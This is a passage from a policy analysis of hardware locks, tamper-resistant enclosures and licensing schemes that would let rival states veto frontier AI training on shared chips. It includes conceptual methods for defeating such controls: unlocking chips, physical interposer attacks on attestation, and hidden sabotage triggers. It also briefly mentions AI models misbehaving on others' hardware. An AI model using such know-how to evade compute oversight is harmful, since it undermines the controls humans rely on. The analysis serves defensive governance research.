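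In the Blackwell version of NVIDIA's NVL72, though, the 72 AI chips in a rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. A lock in the cards would therefore control only the traffic between racks. A's 200,000-chip cluster would fill about 2,800 racks, which could not train a model together without their cards, so B and C could still block the run. They could not stop A from using the 72 chips within a single rack, but that may be tolerable, since the blocs might permit small clusters anyway.

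Making sure the card stays in place is harder. A could pull out the modified cards and fit ordinary ones, unless the enclosure or something in the AI chip prevented it. Petrie and Aarne also warn that data read from the chip's memory passes through several other components before it reaches the card, and a skilled attacker might falsify it along the way. Large data-centre operators have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace. So although an outside company could design the card without the chip maker, it would still need the data-centre operator's cooperation.

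*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes leaving the servers alone and collecting evidence from the cluster's network traffic. This could help to check what A says about its declared chips, but it does not cover chips that A has kept secret. The evidence might persuade B and C to refuse the next licence, though it would not itself stop the chips, so a separate mechanism is needed for that.

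### Thousands of locks in one chip

With a firmware check or a guarantee processor, A has only one target to defeat on each chip. To avoid this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of security blocks into the chip, each of which checks its own licences as described in the previous section.

The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator needs fewer than 100 gates. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

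Each block also performs a small job that the chip cannot do without. It might, for example, act as a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a valid licence, the block stops doing this and the chip's results become useless. Destroying the block would destroy the switch too, so A has to disable the licence check while leaving the switch working, and then do the same in most of the other blocks.

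Suppose A's engineers can free a block without damage 99.9 per cent of the time. If each chip had one block, they would succeed with 999,000 of the million chips. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, all of which had to work, and each attempt to free a block were independent, they would succeed with about 45. The 99.9 per cent figure is invented, and a chip might still be useful with a few faulty blocks, but the example shows how repeating the lock favours the defender.

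This only works if the blocks do not all fail in the same way. A flaw in the signature circuit would be present in every copy, and a stolen licence key would unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block. Some could use signatures that resist quantum computers. Their circuits would probably be larger, but even at ten times the size, a thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of the chip.

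Other blocks could avoid cryptography. In one version, the maker stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives a copy to the authority that issues licences. The block selects 50 of the bits at random, and a valid licence must contain their correct values. A hundred monthly licences would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request. Guessing the rest would take roughly 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

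Shared secrets are a problem for rival states because anybody who can check such a licence can also create one. If the three blocs held the same secret, each could license chips alone. They could instead divide up the chip's blocks, so that a third accepted licences only from A, a third only from B and a third only from C. The chip would run only if every block was licensed, which would create a 3-of-3 rule without any block having to check three signatures. Petrie does not describe this arrangement, and it would not work for a 2-of-3 rule. The blocs would also have to prevent the maker from keeping copies of the secrets.

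Only the chip's designer can add security blocks, and only to future chips. Adding them is fairly routine, because designers often buy ready-made circuits from other companies and insert them into their chips. The blocs would need to examine the layout to make sure every path through the chip depended on several security blocks. Otherwise, A could write software that used only the unguarded paths. Ansari adds that the blocks are vulnerable because they lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

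### Comparing the designs

| | Firmware licensing | FlexHEG built into new chips | FlexHEG in the network card | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | Engineering time, no new parts | A small processor, an enclosure and up to 11 per cent of computing power for encryption | A modified card, an enclosure and about 0.5 per cent of computing power for encryption | About 0.5 per cent of the chip for 10,000 blocks |
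| Help from the chip's maker | Essential | Essential | Useful, but an outside company could build the card | Essential from the design stage |
| Works with existing chips | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What it can control | How much a chip works | Detailed rules about computations | Mainly traffic between servers | How much a chip works |
| Main points of failure | The maker's signing key, a flawed release, the check at start-up | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | The same, and A could remove the card | A flaw shared by all blocks, an unguarded path, stolen licence keys |

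Ansari also considers a cheaper approach, adapting the performance counters that AI chips already contain. These counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them, so he rates this option the weakest against an adversary. He recommends it for domestic regulation, where data-centre operators cooperate, but recommends an enclosed guarantee processor for checks between states.

Combining the guarantee processor with embedded off-switches would make more sense for a shared veto. The guarantee processor could apply detailed rules, and the security blocks would still stop the chip if A bypassed that processor and B and C refused to sign. Firmware licensing could come first. Petrie intended the firmware and hardware versions to use the same licences, so the blocs could set up their signing offices and practise using them before the stronger chips arrived.

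### How long it would take to replace today's chips

Designers would first have to add the lock to new chips, which Petrie and Aarne think would take 1 to 4 years for all the leading chips. The locked chips would then have to displace older ones. Using Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA's sales, they estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one goes on sale. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment, which gives a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years.

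The second wait is short only because companies are buying chips quickly. In Petrie and Aarne's data, NVIDIA's installed computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip were locked and nobody retired the old ones, unlocked chips would provide about 11 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 2.6-fold growth in total AI computing capacity would shorten these waits to about 2.4 and 3.4 years. But if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, unlocked chips would take about five and a half years to fall to 11 per cent.

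Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and the hardware in them might still be in use when AI became far more powerful. When they published this goal in April 2025, their estimate implied that integrated locks would appear in new chips between April 2026 and April 2029, and that those chips would displace older ones between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. The first locked chips could therefore have met the 2027 goal if a manufacturer had started almost immediately, but they could not have replaced the older chips by then.

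The delay is one reason they recommend the network card for an outside project. They thought a firmware update or added components could allow deployment within 2 to 4 years, if these were easy to integrate with current hardware. Otherwise, the project would have to wait for the chip designers.

If a manufacturer began work on an integrated lock in January 2027, the changeover would come between about September 2030 and late 2034 by the same estimate. The timing matters to the three blocs as much as the quality of the lock, because B and C need the lock in place before A becomes dominant. A lock that arrives in 2034 may be too late to preserve any of their bargaining power.

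### What engineers had built by December 2026

The firmware lock and the embedded off-switch exist only as designs. In April 2026, Ansari classed flexHEG, like off-switches, as plausible but without a working prototype.

Some partial flexHEG hardware exists. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. They meant it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could also cite a prototype that takes detailed measurements of an AI chip's power use from outside. Power readings are difficult to fake without altering the hardware, and they can help reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. This prototype tests only the monitoring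 half of the idea, not the lock, because a power meter cannot stop a chip.

Commercial products supply other pieces, such as the H100's signed firmware and the encrypted links in Vera Rubin. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing software that uses a chip's security hardware to produce a signed record of how a developer trained a model. A developer can show this record to an inspector, but can also avoid creating one by running different software.

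Philanthropists have paid for much of the early research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. These included about $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil, $1.2 million for Amodo Design, about $1 million for university teams, and $461,000 for TamperSec. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy requested proposals for prototypes, enclosures that fit existing chips, and attempts to break both. It expected to award between $2 million and $10 million.

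These programmes are small for the task. Petrie and Aarne describe a development project costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its main parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding integration. Even if Longview spent its full $10 million, the two programmes would total about $14 million, and some of that would go to unrelated mechanisms such as chip location checks.

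Longview was also working on an easier problem than a shared veto, which has to withstand A even after A has openly abandoned the agreement. In its call for proposals, Longview concedes that hardware probably cannot stop an overt adversary, a state willing to break the rules openly, and concentrates on covert adversaries, who fear being caught.

### Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it

Most of the designs above stop the chip when a licence is missing. In July 2026, computer architects at Princeton University described four controls that slow AI work instead, by restricting a chip's internal memory system (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*). Three of them act on a cache that stores frequently used data and is shared by the chip's cores. One reduces the cache's usable size, another delays its responses, and the third limits how many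 responses it can send. The fourth control restricts access to the smaller memory inside each core.

The controls add little to a chip's cost because they adapt circuits that designers already know well. Each adds at most about 10,700 flip-flops (circuits that store a single bit), a negligible number on a chip with billions of transistors.

Ma and colleagues tested the controls on a simulated NVIDIA A100 running the kinds of calculation that language models use at inference. When they cut the usable cache to an eighth of its normal size, the chip's speed fell by 80 per cent for processing prompts but only 3 per cent for generating answers. When they made the cache respond eight times more slowly, speed fell by 80 per cent for generating answers and 3 per cent for processing prompts. A lock would therefore need at least two of the controls to slow both stages substantially.

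The slowdown takes effect almost at once. Reducing the cache takes the longest to have its full effect, about 80,000 clock cycles, because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed, this is about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which is nearly a thousand times too long.

This could give B and C a way to respond to smaller breaches. If A were late with a payment, they could sign a licence that let its chips run only at half speed, and A's 17-day run would take 34 days. At a fifth of normal speed it would take 85 days, and A would need all one million locked chips to match the usual output of 200,000. B and C could more credibly threaten to slow A down than to shut it down, because slowing it would do less harm to everyone else.

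The blocs could not use it this way yet. Ma and colleagues have not built a chip, and they tested inference, whereas a veto on new models would have to slow down training. They suggest a signed command from a trusted authority as one possible trigger, but A could block any such command. A shared veto would therefore need a chip that slows down by default and returns to full speed only with a valid licence.

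They also assume that an attacker holding the chip cannot alter its circuits. This is reasonable for their main concern, an AI model that misbehaves while running on somebody else's hardware. But A would own the chips and could take them apart in its laboratories.

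## Protecting the lock from the chip's owner

A owns the buildings that hold its chips and employs the guards, so B and C have to rely mainly on the protection the makers put around the lock before A took delivery.

### Cheating in secret and cheating openly

How strong that protection must be depends on whether A is a covert adversary, which fears being caught, or an overt one, which does not. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company evading its own government's rules could trust only a few employees with the secret. Even Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known cases, involved only dozens of people. They suggest that a state secretly cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and that one that had openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands.

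Against a covert adversary, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can quickly see if somebody has opened it. Suppose A secretly frees 200,000 of the million chips and inspectors examine 20 chips chosen at random. If they always recognise tampering, the chance that they miss it is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent. If A frees only 1,000 chips, the inspectors have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, but 1,000 chips are too few for a frontier training run. A may do best to report the altered chips as lost, so the inspectors would also need to limit how many chips can go missing.

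Tamper evidence is therefore enough for verification, where B and C only want to know whether A is keeping the rules. A veto also has to work when A no longer cares what they know. Once A expels the inspectors, B and C learn nothing new from a broken seal, and A can open every chip it owns. Petrie and Aarne conclude that guaranteeing how a chip will be used in future requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get past the lock.

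Ansari argues for a lower standard, under which tamper resistance doesn't need to be perfect if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for weaker attackers and leaves evidence when the strongest ones try. That standard is reasonable for regulation and for a treaty its members still want to keep. It is not enough when A is dominant and has openly stopped sharing, which is the situation the veto is meant for.

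People on site cannot fully make up for gaps in the lock's protection. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a control regime with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and, as a last resort, cutting the power to a whole data centre. They expect the power cut to remain reliable when other checks leave doubt, but the switch would be on A's territory, and A could remove anybody who tried to use it.

### Detecting an intrusion

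The simplest protections come from nuclear inspections. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals that show when somebody has opened an enclosure, and round-the-clock cameras, which data centres usually have already. Attackers can reportedly defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating them unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting such methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years.

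An enclosure that responds to an attack needs sensors. A common method is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in its walls and continuously measure the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Drilling or cutting through the wall changes the reading. Another method is to send radio waves around the inside and check that they reflect as they did when the maker closed the box. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage changes and unusual temperatures. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that A cannot prevent it by disabling one part.

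These sensors need power at all times, even when the chip is in a lorry or a warehouse. O'Gara and colleagues compare this to shipping refrigerated goods. A battery can supply the power, but A could wait for it to run down. The chip would therefore have to disable itself before the battery failed, which would give every chip in storage an expiry date.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, avoids this problem by deriving a key from the enclosure itself. No two meshes come out of the factory exactly alike. According to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), a circuit can measure these small differences and compute a key that decrypts the device's other secrets. The device doesn't have to store this key while it is switched off. If somebody drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer compute the key.

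PUFs also have limits. They might take seconds to generate the key, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Once the chip is running, the key also passes through ordinary circuits, where someone with laboratory tools might be able to read it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest switching the measuring circuit to active monitoring once it has produced the key, so that the device erases the key and everything it has decrypted if someone later breaks in.

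### Disabling the chip

Most existing tamper-responding devices erase their secrets when somebody breaks in. This works well if the attacker wants the secrets, but A mainly wants to use the chip. The lock can even work without secrets, because it checks licences against public keys, which are no use to a thief. If A opens the enclosure and the device only wipes its memory, A may be left with a working processor and no lock.

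One remedy is to use the enclosure's key to encrypt the chip's firmware or the finely tuned settings that its circuits need, so that the chip would stop working if it lost the key. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated state. State A would have to obtain the firmware or the tuning procedure only once to use it on all its chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

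The more reliable remedy is to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- **Stored charge.** Capacitors inside the enclosure release a voltage that ruins critical parts. This needs no change to the main chip, so engineers could add it to existing designs.
- **Antifuses.** These are tiny connections, open when the chip leaves the factory, that a high voltage permanently closes. The designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only while they have the right pattern. This would be highly effective, but only for new chips.
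- **Nanothermite.** A thin layer of reactive material on the chip's surface burns through its components when a small electrical pulse ignites it. This is the most experimental of the three.

In each case, the response has to finish before A can interrupt it. A would look for ways to disconnect the capacitors or block the pulse, so the sensors would need to protect the destruction mechanism as well as the lock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest letting several mechanisms check and trigger one another, which would prevent an attacker from studying them one at a time.

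Self-destruction also gives A a reason to refuse the chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might hide a backdoor in the system to sabotage another state's hardware. If B could trigger the mechanism remotely, it could destroy A's data centres, whereas a missing licence only leaves the chips idle until somebody signs one. The mechanism should therefore respond only to sensors inside the enclosure and have no way to receive outside commands. A would want to check this before installing the chips.

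### Heat, repairs and the size of the enclosure

An enclosure that keeps tools out also tends to trap heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, but much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other low-power devices.

The barrier could go directly between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Or it could surround both the chip and the cooler. Air-cooled equipment would then need openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metal foam that lets air through but has no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam. In liquid-cooled equipment, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would have to cross the barrier.

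Repairs are another difficulty, because ideally nobody would open the enclosure after the maker closed it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, or at most about 360. At that rate, A's 17-day run on 200,000 chips would have up to about 1,400 hardware interruptions. The table applies the same rate to three sizes of enclosure, using the layout of NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which has four AI chips in each tray.

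| What the enclosure surrounds | AI chips inside | Heat from those chips | Hardware interruptions a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1.2 kilowatts | About 0.15 |
| One tray | 4 | 4.8 kilowatts | About 0.6 |
| One rack | 72 | 86 kilowatts | About 11 |

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, and one that matches a standard rack could hold several types of equipment. But an attacker who gets into a rack reaches 72 chips at once, and the larger surface leaves more room for mistakes. A rack also needs attention more often. If one in five of the faults behind those interruptions were permanent, a share assumed here for illustration, a sealed rack would lose six or seven chips in three years. The makers could include about a tenth more chips than the buyer needs and let the rack work around the failed ones. Petrie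 and Aarne expect working around failures to be easier in the NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches, than in Google's systems, which link chips in a grid.

With an enclosure around each chip, A could replace a failed chip without exposing any others. An attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and rebuilds microscopic circuits. Petrie and Aarne favour adding a larger outer enclosure to make it harder to bring such equipment near the chip. The outer enclosure would have to allow some repairs, and the blocs would need strict rules for repair visits so that A could not disguise an attack as maintenance.

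### The price of a false alarm

Sensors sensitive enough to catch a careful attack may also react to vibration or ordinary changes in temperature or humidity. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes this as a dilemma, because any tolerance for harmless changes also lets some tampering go undetected.

If each chip had one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, a million chips would have 1,000 a year. That is far fewer than the ordinary hardware faults, which could number about 150,000 a year at Llama 3's rate, but each false alarm would permanently destroy a chip. At the price used earlier of about $31,000 per H100, the yearly loss would be $31 million. With one false alarm per chip every 100 years, it would be $310 million, or 1 per cent of what the chips cost.

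These averages assume that the alarms are independent. A failed cooling system could overheat thousands of chips at once, and their temperature sensors might then destroy a whole cluster in minutes. To reduce this risk, a chip could destroy itself only after a clear breach of the mesh, and respond to an ambiguous reading by stopping until all three blocs reauthorise it. But A would then look for attacks that resemble a cooling fault, and B and C would have to judge from a distance whether A's explanation was true.

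### What the highest security rating covers

The best public evidence on strong enclosures comes from FIPS 140, the US government's four-level standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. According to *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide from the security company SecureW2, Level 1 can cover basic software alone, while Level 4 requires a fully hardened device that also resists environmental attacks, such as extreme temperatures. Independent laboratories test each product.

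IBM's 4758, a security card for servers, was the first product to reach the top level, under the original version of the standard. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its sensitive data if it detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4, all made by IBM or a smaller company, Private Machines. One was IBM's 4770 card, listed in NIST's *Certificate #4558*. Another Level 4 product, the ENFORCER R1 from Private Machines, immediately erases its secrets if someone tampers with the enclosure, according to NIST's *Certificate #3932*.

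Certificates under the previous version of the standard, including the 4770's, became historical on 21 September 2026 because a new version had replaced it, not because anyone had found a flaw. NIST validated the ENFORCER R2 that November. It had also validated the H100 in July, but a certificate alone does not show that an enclosure is strong, since the lowest level requires so little.

Nobody had publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines devices when Petrie and Aarne reviewed them, although an older IBM model had been broken. This record is encouraging, but an intelligence agency that had found a way in would probably keep quiet about it. The makers also publish little about how their protections work. This is common in the field, where Petrie and Aarne think attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography. This secrecy would be hard to keep in a shared veto, because B and C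 would insist on examining the design and A probably would too.

These devices are also easier to secure than an AI chip. They protect small amounts of secret data, usually for an owner who wants the protection to work, and they can defeat an attack by erasing that data. Nobody has publicly shown a Level 4 enclosure that can hold a 1,200-watt AI chip and reliably destroy the chip during an attack.

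### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing, the hardware feature that shields data from a machine's owner, has a much worse record against people with physical access. In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The first two worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, developed mainly by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, defeated the latest systems from Intel and AMD. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and hobbyists could buy it second-hand.

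SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also broke attestation on NVIDIA's AI chips, because NVIDIA's version of confidential computing relies on the protected environment of the server's main processor. Attestation is the signed evidence of how a chip is configured and what it is running. If A can forge this evidence, it can claim to be training a permitted model while training something else.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are outside what its product is designed to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations. This choice is defensible for cloud computing, where the provider guards the building and the customer mostly worries about hackers and dishonest staff, but in a shared veto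 the main threat is the building's owner.

The three attacks show that existing confidential computing cannot serve as the lock by itself. The servers had no barrier around the memory connection, so the attacks do not show that a sealed enclosure would fail. If the lock depends on the server's main processor, the enclosure has to contain that processor and its memory as well as the AI chip. A guarantee processor sealed in with the AI chip would avoid this dependence.

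### Freeing one chip and freeing thousands

Someone who wants to steal a model may need to defeat only one chip, because the weights can be copied once they are out. A has to free thousands of chips and keep them working together to escape a veto on a frontier run. A barrier that costs $50,000 per chip to defeat would be a poor defence for a model worth billions, but freeing 200,000 chips at that price would cost $10 billion. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop better tamper resistance anyway to protect their models. The blocs could build on that work, although the companies will mostly be designing against outsiders.

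Suppose each attempt to free a chip from its lock costs $3,000, about a tenth of the chip's price, and each failed attempt destroys the chip. Suppose also that A has 500 workbenches, each of which can handle one chip a day. The table shows what A would need to free 200,000 chips under these invented numbers.

| Attempts that succeed | Chips A must open | Chips destroyed | Cost of the attempts | Time needed |
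|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 222,000 | 22,000 | $0.7 billion | 15 months |
| 50 per cent | 400,000 | 200,000 | $1.2 billion | 26 months |
| 20 per cent | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | $3 billion | 5½ years |

Money is unlikely to stop A in any of these cases, since 200,000 new chips would cost $6.2 billion. Losing chips may not matter much to A either, because a chip that B and C will never license again is worth little to it. Time and the supply of chips limit A more. At a 20 per cent success rate, A would have to open one million chips, as many as the whole agreement covers. Self-destruction therefore matters mainly because it uses up A's stock. The thousands of security blocks described in the previous section would slow A further by multiplying the work on each chip.

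The chip's price is a useful guide to the most a smuggler would spend on unlocking it, because nobody smuggling chips will pay $50,000 to unlock one if an unlocked chip costs $31,000. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats as its main threat a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, the project could spend $100,000 on each, over three times the price of an H100. A dominant state might spend far more, because it would be buying its way out of the agreement and might have no other source of chips. At $100,000 per attempt and a 90 per cent success rate, it would pay about $22 billion to unlock its 200,000 chips, which is less than the million chips cost to buy.

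Tamper evidence also gives B and C more time. If inspectors can detect opened enclosures, A would risk being caught if it unlocked many chips before leaving the agreement, so most of the work has to wait until it leaves. With the numbers in the first row, B and C would then have up to 15 months before A's full cluster was ready. Without inspections, A could do all of the work beforehand and start its run on the day it left.

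A software flaw would remove most of this delay. Suppose 1,000 specialists, each costing $500,000 a year, spend a year looking for a mistake in the code that checks licences. The search would cost $500 million however many chips A used the result on, or $500 per chip for a million chips. If they found a mistake, A could free all the chips it holds within days, without opening or destroying any. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could exploit such a flaw across its entire fleet, and A's AI systems might make the search cheaper, as a later section discusses. A strong enclosure is therefore of little use unless the code inside is small enough to check exhaustively.

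O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that one flaw unlocks only a fraction of the chips. They also point out that companies replace AI chips after about three years, and each new generation can correct the flaws of the last. This replacement cycle helps while A keeps buying locked chips. If A has already unlocked enough old chips to do without the agreement, it has no reason to buy the corrected ones.

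Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to get past, but that states can probably defeat them. They find it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device, which determines whether B and C would have two years or two weeks to respond. B and C could pay independent teams to attack sample chips, and a successful attack would put an upper limit on the cost of breaking the lock. A failure would be harder to interpret, because A could spend a hundred times as much as those teams and would not have to publish what it found.

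## Convincing rival states that the lock is honest

Even if no outsider could break the lock, it would be useless to B and C if its designer had kept a secret way to open it. Since A leads in AI, a company in A probably designs the chips, and A's government could have asked it for a hidden command that lets a chip run without a licence. B and C also have reason to fear that A could use the lock to shut down the chips they buy from it at a chosen moment, or to spy on the work those chips do. A has reason to fear the same from any part that B or C contributes.

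To rule out a hidden way around the lock, the designers must show that a chip always stops when a signature is missing. To rule out sabotage, they must show that it never stops for any other reason, and to rule out spying, that it never sends out anything the blocs have not agreed to.

### The dispute over the H20

China voiced the fear of sabotage and spying in 2025, before any lock existed. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had weakened to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either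 feature.

On 5 August, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a deliberate weakness, whatever its purpose, gives hackers and hostile states a way in. His main example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers soon found flaws in it.

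The denial could not settle whether there was a backdoor, because a company that had built one would also have denied it, and outsiders had no access to the full design. The accusation is also hard to trust, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and gains if they distrust American ones. Rival states negotiating a shared veto would face the same problem, with much more at stake.

Reber's position also poses a problem for a shared veto, because a chip that stops unless three governments sign is a kill switch by most definitions. It would differ from the one China alleged because every owner would know about it and no government could use it in secret. That answers the complaint about hidden control but not Reber's other point, that any mechanism that can stop a chip gives attackers a target.

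### Reviewing an old design or making a new one

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology, which would be better than nothing. For a permanent standard, the blocs could review an existing design, create a new one together or combine parts from different blocs.

Commercial security hardware has drawbacks, although reviewing it looks like the cheapest and fastest option. Makers often build it so tightly into their own processors that other companies could not copy it separately. They also design it to resist attackers weaker than a state, and rush it to market for buyers who cannot easily judge its security.

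Open-source designs avoid some of these problems. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, public designs for the part of a chip that checks its identity and firmware, and to seL4, a small operating-system core. Such projects usually have little money, but governments could easily fund them.

Even a published design can contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie give two American encryption standards as examples, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. People suspected the National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in both because nobody had publicly justified certain design choices. In DES, the unexplained choices were some of its tables, which researchers later found made it unusually resistant to an attack the public had not known about. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, relied on constants that could let whoever had chosen them predict its output, and the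 standards agency NIST eventually withdrew it.

If the three blocs designed the lock jointly, each bloc's engineers would have to explain every choice they made, and the others could reject any that had no good technical reason. Aarne and Petrie expect the group to settle on choices that no major participant finds suspicious. But joint design would take time that B and C may not have. It would also teach A's engineers exactly how the lock works, though A would insist on examining it anyway.

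### Why code is easier to check than an enclosure

The blocs can examine software far more thoroughly than a physical barrier. Every copy of a program is identical, so if three teams check one copy, their result holds for all million chips. Each chip can then report a hash of the firmware it is running, which the blocs can compare with the hash of the version they checked.

If the program is small, the blocs can go further and formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. The seL4 operating system kernel has such a proof. The proof covers every possible input, including ones no tester would think of, but not mistakes in the specification or faults in the underlying hardware. The blocs would therefore still have to agree on exactly what the lock should do.

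The logical design of a chip also suits this kind of checking, because it describes precisely how signals combine. This favours a guarantee processor, which rivals could examine in full, over locks scattered through a proprietary AI chip. The rivals would then have to check that the factory had followed the design.

An enclosure has no comparable specification. To write one, its designers would have to say how it responds to every drill, laser, chemical and change of temperature, including tools not yet invented. Each enclosure also differs slightly from the next, and a serious test usually destroys the one tested. Even if an enclosure survived a hundred attacks, the blocs couldn't be sure that it would survive others, including any that its designer knew about and kept secret.

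Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the blocs could probably adapt and check existing firmware and processor designs, but might have to develop the enclosure together from the beginning.

### Combining parts from rival blocs

If the blocs cannot work together, each could supply its own version of the same part. In Aarne and Petrie's example, two blocs each design and make a security processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. The device locks down if their outputs differ. If one bloc's processor approves an unlicensed job, the other's output will not match and the job stops. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device, unless it thought the blocs were colluding.

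Some component still has to compare the outputs, and everyone must trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They think doubling the security parts might raise the overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the device's cost, which they consider bearable. They leave the technical details open, and some look tricky. For example, two uncompromised processors will produce different outputs if each generates its own random numbers, so the specification would have to give them a shared source.

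Redundancy protects well against a hidden exit, but it makes sabotage easier. Suppose C builds its processors to give a wrong answer when they encounter a secret trigger, such as a rare sequence of words. C could plant those words on a web page that A is likely to use as training data. When A's chips process the page, the output of C's processors would differ from that of the others, and the chips would lock down.

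Under a 3-of-3 rule, C can already stop A's chips by refusing to sign. The trigger would be more dangerous because it would act in the middle of a licence, C could call it an accident, and C could use it against A while keeping its own chips running. An unintended fault in C's processors could also stop everyone's chips.

With three processors, the blocs could let a majority decide. The choice works like the choice of k for signatures:

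| Processors that must agree before a job can run | Dishonest designs needed to free a chip | Dishonest designs needed to halt it |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | One | Three |
| Two of three | Two | Two |
| All three | Three | One |

Under a majority rule, no single bloc can secretly free a chip or halt it. The rule also shows which processor disagreed, whereas with only two processors a mismatch does not show which is wrong. But A can make its own processor dishonest from the start, so it needs to corrupt only one of the other two designs to get a majority. B and C would probably prefer to require all three to agree, and A would probably prefer a majority rule.

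Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to avoid some of this: each bloc could design the enclosures for the other's chips, since it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. In the running example, B and C would build the enclosures for A. If they included a secret way in, they would still need physical access to A's data centres to use it. A would still have to check that a self-destructing enclosure did not respond to outside commands.

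The same swap would not work for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licence check could let the designing bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

### Watching the factory

A perfect design is no help if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie describe how the blocs could oversee production, mainly of the guarantee processors:

1. The manufacturing equipment makes only the agreed design, and an international representative has to authorise any change.
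2. Cameras and staff from each major bloc watch the production line, and background checks look for workers with links to intelligence agencies.
3. The factory sends its processors to randomly chosen testing sites, where somebody other than the manufacturer tests every one.
4. The devices travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
5. Inspectors take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine these much more closely.
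6. Each customer receives a random selection of the remaining devices.

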